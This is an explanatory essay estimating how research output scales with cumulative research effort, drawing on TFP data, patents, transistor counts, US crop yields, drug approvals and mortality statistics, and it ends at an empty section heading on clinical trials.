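In the equation above, a hundred researchers make as much progress in one year as ten make in ten years. In practice, a hundred people working at the same time will probably repeat some of each other's work. Economists allow for this by replacing S with S^λ, where λ is the duplication parameter. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the progress they make that year.

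With λ = 0.75, ten researchers over ten years achieve 1.8 times as much as a hundred researchers in one year. Progress then depends on when the effort took place as well as on its total, so R alone no longer determines the technology level. A returns curve in R still exists if effort grows at a steady exponential rate. The sum of S^λ over time is then proportional to R^λ, and

A ≈ constant × R^(λ/β)

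so γ is λ/β.

A lower λ leaves γ about the same because it also lowers the estimate of β. Some of the apparent decline in research productivity is attributed to duplicated research instead. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75 in the working paper, the estimated aggregate decline slowed from 5.3% a year to 4.1%. That lowers β from 3.4 to about 2.6, so λ/β is still 0.29. We can therefore estimate the ratio of λ to β from a history of steady growth, but not their separate values.

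The separate values matter when effort changes suddenly. If a donor doubled a field's budget for one year, λ = 0.75 would mean 68% more progress that year instead of 100%, though the long-run curve looks the same. Predictions of the effects of a rapid expansion based on the historical curve will therefore be too optimistic.

### Does technology grow in a straight line?

Calculating γ from β assumes the form of the equation. The fall in the marginal return gives a rough estimate of γ without that assumption. Research productivity fell 41-fold in percentage terms, but TFP rose by a factor of about 3.3 if it grew at 1.65% a year. A 1% improvement is therefore a bigger step now, and the absolute gain in TFP per researcher fell by a factor of about 12.

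If cumulative effort rose 23-fold, as current effort did, the marginal return would have fallen 23-fold under a logarithm and about 8-fold under a power law with γ = 0.32. The actual fall was between the two and corresponds to γ of about 0.2. This estimate depends heavily on TFP growth in the first and last decades. If TFP growth in the 2000s had been a third lower, the estimate would be 0.07, and if it had been a third higher, 0.29. If research had grown more slowly before the 1930s, cumulative effort would have risen less than 23-fold, and the estimate would also be lower.

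In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon argues that TFP grows linearly. He compared the usual exponential model, in which each year's gain is proportional to the current level, with an additive model, in which the expected gain is the same every year. Percentage growth therefore slows in the additive model, as it did for American corn. The additive model gave better long-term forecasts. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, it also fitted better in every country with TFP data, and American TFP has grown linearly for about 90 years.

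This would support the logarithmic law. Research effort grows at a steady 4.3% a year, so if TFP grows linearly, its level rises with the logarithm of cumulative effort, and γ is zero.

γ can be zero even though Bloom and colleagues found a β of about 3. If TFP were rising in a straight line, fitting their equation to it would still give a finite β. With effort growing at 4.3% a year, β would be 3.2 when TFP growth was 2% a year and 5.3 once it had slowed to 1%. A single β averaged over the whole period therefore cannot rule out a logarithm. The test is whether β keeps rising as technology advances, which depends on whether percentage growth keeps slowing.

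*Is Growth Additive?*, a later paper by Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), supports the additive model. It uses Bayesian estimation, which starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it on the data. The American data favoured the additive model over the exponential one, even when the additive model was given a low prior probability. Professional forecasts also fitted the additive model.

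However, a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* pointed to a reanalysis in which exponentials did better over longer periods. On that view, a straight line does better on recent data mostly because of how the models treat random errors. This worry is reasonable because a slowly growing exponential is nearly straight over a few decades, so the choice between the two models can depend on the noise.

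Using British data starting in 1600 and American data starting in 1890, Philippon also found that the size of the annual gain changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, so a single line does not fit the whole period. A logarithm might therefore describe returns within one of these periods but not across all of them. A logarithm fitted to nineteenth-century progress would have underestimated progress in the twentieth century if new technologies raised the gain from each doubling of effort.

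Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, asks why research should be expected to deliver constant percentage growth. If ideas add to technology instead of multiplying it, as in the additive model, the 41-fold decline in research productivity exaggerates how much harder research has become, and the 12-fold decline in absolute gains is the better measure. Even a 12-fold decline is far too large to be consistent with constant returns.

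### New kinds of product

Perhaps each technology runs into diminishing returns while people keep inventing new ones. Steam power gave way to electricity, and semiconductors and gene editing came later. Studies of individual technologies would then find falling research productivity, even if it were not falling in the economy as a whole.

Bloom and colleagues argue from aggregate data that research productivity would have fallen even if all growth came from inventing new products rather than improving existing ones. If research productivity had stayed constant in that case, a 23-fold rise in researchers should have raised growth 23-fold, but growth stayed level or declined.

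Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the aggregate data would look the same if almost all the additional researchers had worked on improving existing products, while a constant number worked on inventing new ones with constant success. They consider this unlikely because they know of no growth model in which a growing population would keep the number of such inventors fixed. The data would also look the same if firms had shifted towards "defensive" research, which protects their market position without improving technology. In that case, productive research effort grew less than 23-fold, and γ is higher than the estimates above.

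New products matter when comparing individual fields, even if they do not reverse the economy-wide result. The aggregate γ includes gains from opening new fields, so returns within a typical old field could diminish faster than in the economy as a whole. Fields also differ so much that the aggregate is a poor estimate for any one of them.

### Are ideas or growth getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues measure the output of research by the growth that follows it, so anything else that slows growth looks like a decline in research productivity. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such a decline from other causes of slow growth by using patents to measure ideas. They linked American patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021, then studied how research leads to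 patents and how patents lead to growth.

The number of patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times its initial level by the 2010s. Patents also responded more strongly to R&D spending over time. When a firm increased its stock of past R&D by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.5% in the late 1970s and by nearly 5% in the 2010s. These results are probably conservative because skilled wages generally rose faster than consumer prices, so the number of effective researchers grew less than price-adjusted spending.

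Among the publicly traded firms in Compustat, patents per R&D dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. These firms' share of American patents also fell, from 63% to 55%. The firm-level sample used by Bloom and colleagues therefore misses a growing part of American invention, much of it outside manufacturing.

Fort and colleagues checked whether patents had become less valuable by counting citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both measures were higher per R&D dollar at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged around the personal computer and internet boom and then fell back. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker also stayed about as strong as before, which would be unlikely if patent quality had fallen steadily. Patent data exclude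 trade secrets and other unpatented ideas, which may have become harder to find.

The decline was in growth that patents did not account for. After controlling for patents, employment, size and age, Fort and colleagues found that the average firm grew more slowly in later years. They suggest firms may be gaining less from other firms' ideas. Regulation and market structure could also contribute.

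These findings make it less clear that fishing out, where people make the easy discoveries first, explains the decline. They change the returns curve from research effort to productivity much less. In the data of Fort and colleagues, real R&D spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, much as in the TFP data. If the weaker growth came from causes unrelated to research, γ would be higher than TFP-based estimates. If it came from weaker spillovers between firms, research would really be achieving less for the economy.

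If progress were measured in patents, γ would be above one, because each unit of effort produced more patents than before. But counting patents treats them all as equally valuable.

### Evidence from other countries

Ideas cross borders, which makes it hard to estimate γ from one country's research. Jones points out that Luxembourg and Singapore grow partly because of ideas invented elsewhere. Dividing Singapore's productivity growth by the growth of its research effort would therefore give a poor estimate of the returns to research.

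The problem is smaller but still present for the United States, which does a large share of the world's research. The number of researchers in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, has grown 3.4-fold since 1981. With China and Russia included, the total grew 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues report in their appendix that the fall in research productivity would be about the same or larger with these wider counts. If foreign research has grown faster than American research and Americans benefit from it, estimates based on domestic effort overstate γ.

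Europe's slowdown is another reason for caution about inferring research productivity from TFP. Philippon's additive model suggests that American TFP has kept rising by stable amounts, while TFP in the euro area has slowed since the late 1990s. Both regions can draw on much the same published science and commercial technology, so a worldwide shortage of easy ideas should have slowed both. The difference probably has more to do with how well each economy adopts ideas and moves workers and capital to where they are most useful. An economist who estimated γ from euro-area TFP would count that slowdown as diminishing returns to research.

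## Research productivity in computer chips and crops

Transistors per chip and bushels per acre measure what researchers achieve more directly than economy-wide productivity does. For transistor counts, γ is about 5, which means steeply increasing returns. For corn and wheat yields, it is close to zero, so each doubling of research effort has added roughly the same number of bushels per acre.

### Research effort in the chip industry

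Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues assumed that this rate held from 1971 to 2014, so their result depends entirely on how fast research effort grew. They added up the R&D budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. Counting only American companies would have left out much of the industry, since they account for just under half of the world's chip sales even today, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025).

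Conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung research many things besides chips, so Bloom and colleagues used the share of each company's patents that concerned semiconductors to estimate how much of its research budget to count. Their "broad" measure applies this adjustment only to conglomerates and counts specialist chip companies' entire research budgets. The "narrow" measure applies it to every company, which makes a big difference for Intel, where semiconductors fell from 75% of patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Some versions also give half weight to conglomerates and to newer companies that mostly make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars.

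The table shows how much the counting rule matters. The last column divides the 35% growth in transistor counts by the growth in effort.

| Counting rule | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth in effort per year | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, half weight for conglomerates | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad, half weight for conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
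| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The two bottom rows mostly reflect the growth of Intel, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. But γ is well above one even in these rows.

Cumulative effort may have grown faster than current effort, because chip research was still young in 1971. If companies had done only five years' worth of research at the 1971 rate by 1971, cumulative effort would have risen about 50-fold by 2014 instead of 18-fold, and γ would be about 3.8.

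### Why chips have mild diminishing returns

Because transistor counts grew at a steady rate, an 18-fold rise in effort means that research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8% by the 35% annual growth in transistor counts gives a β of about 0.2, so γ is 5 and each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies the transistor count by 2^5, or 32. This is consistent with the timing, since research effort doubled about every ten years and transistor counts double five times in ten years under Moore's law.

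Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, where it fell by about 5% a year, yet β is far lower for chips because they advanced much further. Each doubling of the transistor count reduced the industry's research productivity by only 13%, but there were more than twenty doublings. In the economy, with a β of 3.1, a doubling of TFP would reduce research productivity by 88%, and TFP went through fewer than two doublings between the 1930s and the 2000s.

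Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept adding researchers because computer chips are useful in many industries. Demand grew fast enough to make the next doubling worthwhile, even though it required more researchers. Rapidly falling research productivity can therefore be a sign that a field is doing well.

A γ of 5 applies to the number of transistors, not their value. If each doubling of the number adds the same amount of value, returns in value are exactly logarithmic. If each doubling instead makes a chip 5% more valuable, γ for value is about 0.35, and at 15% it is about one. So the data on Moore's law are compatible with almost any view of the returns to chip research, depending on how much people gain from more transistors. Chip buyers also care about energy use and the cost of computing, which has fallen along with the cost of each transistor.

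### Chips since 2014

Transistor counts have kept rising. The count in AMD's data-centre processors doubled about every two years, from 12.5 billion in 2017 to 185 billion in 2025. Part of this gain came from joining several pieces of silicon in one package, so the number of transistors per square millimetre rose more slowly.

The research series ends in 2014. If effort kept growing at 6.8% a year, it had slightly more than doubled by 2025, to about 38 times its 1971 level. The industry could probably afford this. According to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), chip sales reached a record $795.6 billion in 2025, although sales can jump in a boom without a matching rise in research.

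Plausible errors in this guess would not bring γ close to zero. If effort had grown by 10% a year since 2014 while counts still doubled every two years, γ for the recent period would be 3.5. If counts had doubled only every three years and effort had grown at its old rate, γ would be 3.4.

### Four crops and two definitions of research

Crops make a good comparison because the product has changed so little. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* points out that an ear of corn, unlike a telephone, is much the same as it was fifty years ago. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Corn yields averaged a record 186.5 bushels per acre in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Crop Production 2025 Summary* (2026). In November 2025, the department's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2025) forecast 53.3 bushels of wheat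 per acre, and Pro Farmer's *USDA Report Snapshot* listed forecasts of 53.0 bushels of soybeans and 919 pounds of cotton per acre.

Bloom and colleagues measured effort by adding public and private research spending on each crop. Their narrow definition covers only cross-breeding and genetic modification of seeds, including for insect resistance and herbicide tolerance. The broad definition adds research on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides. Neither includes research on farm machinery or on what happens after the harvest.

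The next table gives the results for 1969 to 2009, with two estimates of γ. The first is 1/β, which cannot be zero when β is positive. Like the rougher estimate for TFP, the second uses the change in the absolute gain per researcher (here in bushels or pounds) and assumes that cumulative effort rose by the same factor as current effort.

| Crop and research counted | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | β | γ = 1/β | γ from gains per researcher |
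|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, seed only | 23.0-fold | 52.2-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 | −0.1 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | 12.0-fold | 4.5 | 0.22 | −0.2 |
| Soybeans, seed only | 23.4-fold | 18.7-fold | 6.3 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Wheat, seed only | 6.1-fold | 11.7-fold | 6.8 | 0.15 | −0.2 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold | 3.7 | 0.27 | −0.4 |
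| Cotton, seed only | 10.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | −0.9 | none | above 1 |

Cotton is the exception. Under the broad definition, effort rose only 1.7-fold over forty years while the percentage growth of yields nearly tripled, so each researcher achieved more at the end than at the start. This implies a negative β, which could not last, because growth would keep accelerating even with a constant number of researchers. More likely, cotton yields happened to grow unusually slowly around 1969 and unusually fast around 2009. Bloom and colleagues smoothed the yields to remove the effects of weather, but the estimates for all the crops are still fragile because they depend on the two ends of a noisy series.

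### Bushels per doubling of effort

Corn and wheat are slightly below zero in the last column because their annual gains in bushels shrank by about a quarter over the period. Soybean gains doubled. For corn and wheat, a logarithm describes the yield itself quite well, though it slightly overestimates growth.

More recent corn yields have also risen in nearly a straight line. In USDA's annual figures (2026), the average yield rose from 131.8 bushels per acre in 1996–2000 to 178.6 in 2021–2025, or about 1.9 bushels a year. Percentage growth slowed from about 1.4% a year to 1.0%. If research effort has kept growing at its average rate under the broad definition, 4.2% a year, it doubles about every 17 years and each doubling adds about 31 bushels per acre. Under the narrow definition, effort doubles every nine years and each doubling adds about 17 bushels. The estimate of γ is zero under both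 definitions.

Thirty years of yields cannot prove that growth is linear. An exponential curve through the same two averages stays within 2 bushels of the straight line, while the drought of 2012 cut the yield to 123.1 bushels, about 35 below the trend. That exponential would imply a γ of about 0.3 under the broad definition. The longer record favours the line, since percentage growth has slowed. *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) reports that corn yields grew by an average of 3.0% a year from 1936 to 2005, and that yields of the main grain crops grew markedly more slowly after 1990 than in the four decades before.

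The measure of effort is a bigger source of doubt. In Clancy's earlier example, corn research was roughly level between 1980 and 2008, which is hard to reconcile with a 23-fold rise from 1969 to 2009. If effort really was level, γ for those years was one instead of zero. The same harvests can therefore support either constant or logarithmic returns, depending on what people count as research and which year they start from.

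### The lag between research and harvest

All these estimates compare yields with research done in the same years. A new crop variety takes years to develop and test, farmers take more years to adopt it, and its effect then fades as pests adapt or something better replaces it. Alston and colleagues compared productivity in individual American states from 1949 to 2002 with public research spending since 1890, and found that the lag between research and its effect on productivity was much longer than most economists assume. Statistical models that assume too short a lag tend to exaggerate the return on research.

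Ortiz-Bobea, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Large increases in public R&D investment are needed to avoid declines*, estimated the lag and the returns together. They relate agricultural TFP, A, to a knowledge stock, K, which is a weighted sum of public research spending over the previous fifty years:

ln A = constant + 0.5 ln K + effect of weather

Weights that peak about 30 years after the money is spent best explain past productivity. The coefficient of 0.5 means a 1% larger stock raises productivity by about 0.5%. Earlier studies of public research found a coefficient of about 0.3, and so did Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues when they allowed for a steady upward trend from other causes. In a study of 48 developing countries, cited in Global Agriculture's *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology*, output per unit of land rose by 0.44% for each 1% increase in research spending.

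If spending grows at a steady rate, K grows at the same rate as cumulative effort, and the coefficient is an estimate of γ. In Alston and colleagues' data, spending on public agricultural research grew by 3.8% a year after inflation from 1889 to 2006, and productivity grew by 1.87% a year from 1936 to 2002. Dividing productivity growth by spending growth gives a cruder estimate of 0.49, which is nearly the same as the coefficient.

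This estimate is higher than most of those for single crops, but it uses a different measure of progress. Farm productivity includes savings in labour and land as well as higher yields, but it leaves out much of the benefit of better seed, because official statistics treat it as an improved input. The equation also assumes a power law, so fitting it gives the best value of the exponent but doesn't test whether a logarithm would fit better.

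A long lag distorts an estimate of γ only slightly if effort has always grown at the same rate, because research effort thirty years ago was growing as fast as it is today. It distorts the estimate much more when the growth rate changes. American public spending on agricultural research grew by only 0.5% a year between 1970 and 2020. Dividing productivity growth of even 1% a year by that figure would give a γ of 2, even though much of the productivity growth came from research done before 1970. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues note that most of the effect of the recent stagnation and decline in spending has yet to reach farms. If spending picks up again while productivity growth slows, the same calculation will give a γ that is too low.

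The knowledge stock also differs from cumulative effort in that old research eventually stops counting toward it. With constant spending, cumulative effort keeps growing and so does progress, though ever more slowly, but the knowledge stock levels off and productivity stops growing.

### Research that keeps yields from falling

One reason for letting old research expire is that pests, weeds and diseases evolve. A wheat variety that resists today's fungus may be useless in twenty years, so some scientists have to work just to keep yields from falling. Agricultural economists call this maintenance research. The need for it may partly explain why American corn yields grew by only 0.01% a year between 1866 and 1935, even though public agricultural research was growing from the late 1880s. Alston and colleagues warn against treating those decades as a time without innovation, because farmers were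 moving crops into new regions and fighting new pests.

Yield data don't capture this work, which makes γ look too low. Suppose that without new research corn would lose 1% of its yield each year. Researchers would have to replace 1.3 bushels a year before yields could rise from 130 bushels, and 1.8 before they could rise from 180. If the net gain stayed at 1.9 bushels a year, the gross gain would have risen from 3.2 to 3.7. With effort growing by 4.2% a year for 25 years, γ would be about 0.14 instead of zero, and higher if losses were faster.

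Climate change adds to the research needed to maintain farm productivity. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues project that it will lower American agricultural productivity by 8% to 13% by 2050, depending on emissions. Offsetting the loss would take a knowledge stock 17% to 28% larger. Because research takes a long time to raise productivity, public research spending would have to grow by 5.2% to 7.8% a year from 2021 to 2050 to build that stock. By 2050, annual spending would be about five to ten times its starting level, and the extra cost over the period would be $208 billion to $434 billion.

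All that money would only keep productivity from falling, as the Stanford research institute SIEPR (2025) noted in its account of the work. Raising productivity would cost more. Anyone plotting productivity against spending over those thirty years would see a flat line and conclude that research had achieved nothing, even though the model assumes an exponent of 0.5 throughout.

Food Tank's *Growing Agricultural Research and Development Can Strengthen U.S. Food Systems* (2026) describes a proposal for $100 billion in new public research spending over ten years, or about $10 billion a year on top of a budget that was about $5 billion in 2020. The climate estimates average $7 billion to $14 billion a year, with most of the money spent late in the period. Spending it earlier would do more good by 2050 if the thirty-year lag is right.

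### Spillovers and other measurement problems

Both chips and crops benefit from research that these counts leave out. Chip designers use advances in materials science, and plant breeders use genetics. Bloom and colleagues note that such spillovers make a field's own researchers look more productive, so spillovers could explain a decline in productivity only if they were larger in the early years. Spillovers can still bias γ upwards if the outside research grew faster than the field's own.

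Foreign research is one possible source. The American share of the world's public spending on agricultural research fell from 20.2% in 1960 to 11.5% in 2011, according to Food Tank, and China now spends about twice as much as the United States. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues found that their estimate changed little when they adjusted for trends in a more sophisticated way, which suggests that foreign research contributes little. Agricultural research may be less useful outside the country where it was done, because a variety bred for one soil and climate often does poorly in another.

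Missing early research would have the opposite effect. Small companies that disappeared long ago are easy to overlook, and leaving them out makes effort seem to grow faster than it did. Bloom and colleagues took care to include early chip companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. If they still missed half of the industry's research in 1971 and none in 2014, the true rise in effort would be 9-fold and γ would be nearly 7.

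Transistor counts and yields also measure only part of what researchers were trying to achieve. A pest-resistant crop may save a farmer money on pesticide without producing a larger harvest, and drought tolerance makes no difference in a wet year. Clancy calculates that the share of corn research aimed at yields would need to have fallen by 83% to 95% to explain the whole decline in research productivity, which seems far too much. A smaller shift could still affect γ, because if researchers produced more and more of these other benefits while yields rose in a straight line, the total value of their work grew faster than the logarithm of cumulative effort.

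Measured progress in corn yields depends on whether yield is counted per plant or per acre. Clancy found that an Iowa corn plant produced about as much corn in 2020 as in 1963, but yields per acre more than doubled because farmers planted more than twice as many plants on each acre. Yield per acre is the better measure of what the research was worth to farmers, because they pay for land by the acre.

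## Research productivity in medicine

Medicine has natural units of progress, new drugs and years of life, so there is less need to choose between absolute and percentage gains than with chips or crops. With either unit, the estimated γ is close to zero for long stretches of the past seventy years, but it varies a lot depending on the disease, the measure of effort and the year the data end.

### Drug approvals per dollar

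In 2012, the equity analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. That rate amounts to a hundredfold decline by 2010. They named the trend Eroom's Law, which is "Moore's Law" with "Moore" spelled backwards. They counted the new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and adjusted the R&D spending of the drug and biotechnology industries for inflation. Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while the cost of each drug rose.

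Suppose the FDA approves 25 drugs every year, and annual spending starts at $1 billion and doubles every nine years. If spending had long been growing at that rate, companies would have spent about $13 billion by the start.

| Years | Spending in the period | Cumulative spending at the end | New drugs | Drugs per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | $13 billion | $26 billion | 225 | 17.3 |
| 10–18 | $26 billion | $52 billion | 225 | 8.7 |
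| 19–27 | $52 billion | $104 billion | 225 | 4.3 |
| 28–36 | $104 billion | $208 billion | 225 | 2.2 |

Each doubling of cumulative spending adds 225 drugs, so returns are logarithmic and γ is zero. When the number of drugs approved each year is constant, Eroom's Law and the law of logarithmic returns are the same claim.

Large errors in measuring effort would not change this result. Scannell and his colleagues adjusted spending for inflation instead of wages, which overstates the growth of effort. They also counted only industry's spending. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) covered 356 drugs from 2010 to 2019 and found that the US National Institutes of Health had spent no less on the research behind them than industry had. Industry budgets may therefore leave out half of the effort. But if approvals are flat, γ is zero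 for any measure of effort that grows exponentially. Slower growth in effort would only increase the number of drugs per doubling.

When approvals are not flat, the estimate of γ depends heavily on the choice of years. Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise starting in 1970, with spending adjusted for wages. By 2007, effort had risen ninefold and the number of drugs per unit of effort had fallen elevenfold, so annual approvals were slightly lower than at the start and γ was about −0.1. Approvals then recovered. Over the whole period to 2015, effort grew by 6.0% a year and productivity fell by 3.5% a year, so approvals grew by about 2.5% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 6.0 gives a γ of about 0.4, which is 0.5 higher than the estimate from the data ending in 2007.

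### The change after 2010

Annual drug approvals have roughly doubled since about 2010. Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that the number of drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around then and has been roughly flat since.

Taken literally, a flat number of drugs per dollar means constant returns, or a γ of one. A single decade is weak evidence for this, because drugs take so long to develop that much of the spending behind approvals in the 2010s came before 2010.

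Approvals may also have levelled off at the higher rate. The record is 59 in a year, set in 2018, according to Hume's *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far* (2026). The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025* lists 46 for that year, or 58 including products from the FDA's separate centre for biologics, which handles vaccines and gene therapies. Hume counted 46 in the first three quarters of 2026, and Brooks's *FDA News Recap* (2026) counted 22 in the third quarter alone. At the average pace for those three quarters, the 2026 total would be about 61. If approvals now stay between 45 and 60 a year while spending keeps growing exponentially, returns will be logarithmic again, with about twice as many drugs per doubling of spending as before.

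The trend in costs is less clear. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an article in a biotechnology investor's newsletter, The Century of Biology, reports that the decline has continued. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* gives some support for a slower decline. Among the world's largest drug companies, the average cost of taking a late-stage drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. That is a 2.2-fold rise, part of which is probably inflation, whereas Eroom's Law would imply a 3.2-fold rise over the same fifteen years. Large companies also buy many of their drugs from smaller ones, so their costs may not match those of the whole industry.

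### Patients and value

Newer drugs tend to help fewer people. Scannell cites a 2020 analysis by Ringel and colleagues, who found that the number of eligible patients per drug fell as approvals rose, partly because companies were working more on rare diseases. Modern genetics has made it easier to find the causes of rare diseases and the patients who have them, but it has helped much less with common diseases, where single genes matter less. About half of the novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

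If approvals doubled and the number of patients per drug halved, new drugs would reach the same number of patients each year as before. The γ for patients would still be zero, even though the γ for drugs had risen to about one.

The number of patients is also an imperfect measure, because some drugs help far more than others. Scannell points out that most new drugs offer only marginal gains, while the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 let billions of people return to normal life. Financial returns also depend heavily on a few drugs. Deloitte's estimate of large drug companies' expected return on research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the new obesity treatments, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%.

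Profits are not the same as health, but Cotton-Barratt's law excludes this situation, in which one discovery is worth far more than the others. An estimate of γ for the total value of new drugs would depend mostly on whether the last few years of data happened to include a vaccine or an obesity drug.

### Why each drug costs more

Scannell and his colleagues gave four main explanations for the decline, and Scannell still thinks they are broadly right for the years up to 2010.

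"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) calls one cause of the decline the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would be hard to sell if they all had to be better than the Beatles' songs, and a new drug has to be better than the old ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. Generic drugs often cost about a tenth as much as the branded versions. Generics made up a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% today. Companies therefore have little reason to keep working on diseases that already have good drugs, and move on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

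Another explanation is that regulators have become more cautious. Since the thalidomide disaster led Congress to tighten the law in 1962, each drug scandal has tended to add requirements, and regulators have rarely removed any. Scannell now blames regulators less, because they reflect what the public expects. Few people would want to go back to 1950, when doctors treated many patients as experimental material.

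Companies also overspent. Research had been so profitable that they tended to respond to problems by adding money and people.

The last explanation is that companies put too much faith in molecular biology and in testing huge numbers of compounds. About 90% of projects fail in people, although nearly all presumably worked in animals or cells. Scannell's later work suggests that raising the correlation between a laboratory model's results and clinical outcomes by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds. Good models lose their commercial value because they lead to good drugs, which become cheap generics, and this leaves companies working on the diseases with poor models.

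Scannell thinks some opportunities have run out, but not ideas in general, because many biological targets are unexplored and the number of possible compounds is practically infinite. Overspending and stricter rules could have made drugs more expensive even if good ideas were as easy to find as ever.

Whether γ must then be higher than zero depends on how the other causes worked. Suppose that by 2010 stricter rules and wasted money had made the same piece of research cost ten times as much as in 1950. The hundredfold rise in spending then bought only ten times as much research. Approvals were flat while this corrected measure of effort grew, so γ is still zero. But effort doubled every 18 years instead of every nine, so each doubling produced 450 drugs instead of 225.

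Suppose instead that research cost the same as before, but regulators and doctors rejected nine out of ten drugs that they would have accepted in 1950. Output would then have risen tenfold by 1950 standards while effort rose a hundredfold, so γ would be 0.5.

Rising trial costs fit the first example. According to The Century of Biology, George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, has said that a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. Competition from generics is closer to the second example. A donor should be wary of using the higher γ in that case, though, because a new antidepressant that is no better than a cheap old one adds little to anyone's health, even if it was hard to invent.

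### Years of life saved

Bloom and colleagues also measured the output of medical research in years of life, which avoids counting drugs. To calculate the years saved by progress against a disease, they multiplied three numbers: the share of all deaths that the disease causes, the average years of life lost by each person who dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, people who die of it lose an average of 12 years, and its death rate falls by 3%, the average gain is 0.09 years per person, or 90 years per 1,000 people.

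Figures for research spending on a particular disease are hard to find, so the measure of effort is the number of papers about the disease in PubMed, a database of medical publications. A narrower measure counts only papers that PubMed's subject headings link to clinical trials. The results in the next table cover 1975 to 2006 for cancer and 1968 to 2011 for heart disease. As with crops, the estimates of γ assume that cumulative effort rose by the same factor as current effort.

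| Disease and measure of effort | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.85 |
| All cancers, trials | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold | 0.4 |
| Breast cancer, publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | −0.2 |
| Breast cancer, trials | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold | −0.1 |
| Heart disease, publications | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 0.0 |
| Heart disease, trials | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold | 0.0 |

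For heart disease, γ is zero with either measure of effort, because the annual gain in years of life was about the same at the end as at the start. For all cancers, the annual gain nearly tripled, so the estimate of γ depends on whether effort rose 3.5-fold or 14-fold.

The averages for cancer also combine two opposite trends. Research productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s, so γ was above one, and then fell steeply. In 1985, each paper on a cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 with just over one. For breast cancer, the number fell from about 16 to less than one. The annual gain from progress against cancer overall peaked at over 100 years of life per 1,000 people around 1990 and dropped to about 60 in the 2000s, even though researchers were publishing more than ever, so γ was negative then. A γ of 0.4 does not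 describe either period. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas become easier to find at first and harder later.

Screening may explain part of this pattern. The cancer death rates are based on the share of patients who survive five years after diagnosis. If a doctor finds a tumour two years earlier, the patient is more likely to be alive five years after the diagnosis, even if the date of death is the same. Screening for breast and prostate cancer spread quickly in the United States in the 1980s and early 1990s, around the time of the peak. The heart disease figures don't have this problem, because they use deaths among everyone aged 55 to 64. But many of those gains came from people not developing heart disease, and medical research was only partly responsible for that.

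Overall life expectancy has risen almost linearly. Americans have gained about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and the life expectancy of women in the longest-lived country has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Because research grew exponentially, this linear rise again gives a γ of zero. But American life expectancy grew about twice as fast in the first half of the twentieth century, when there was far less medical research, so research was clearly not the only cause.

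### Have clinical trials really multiplied?

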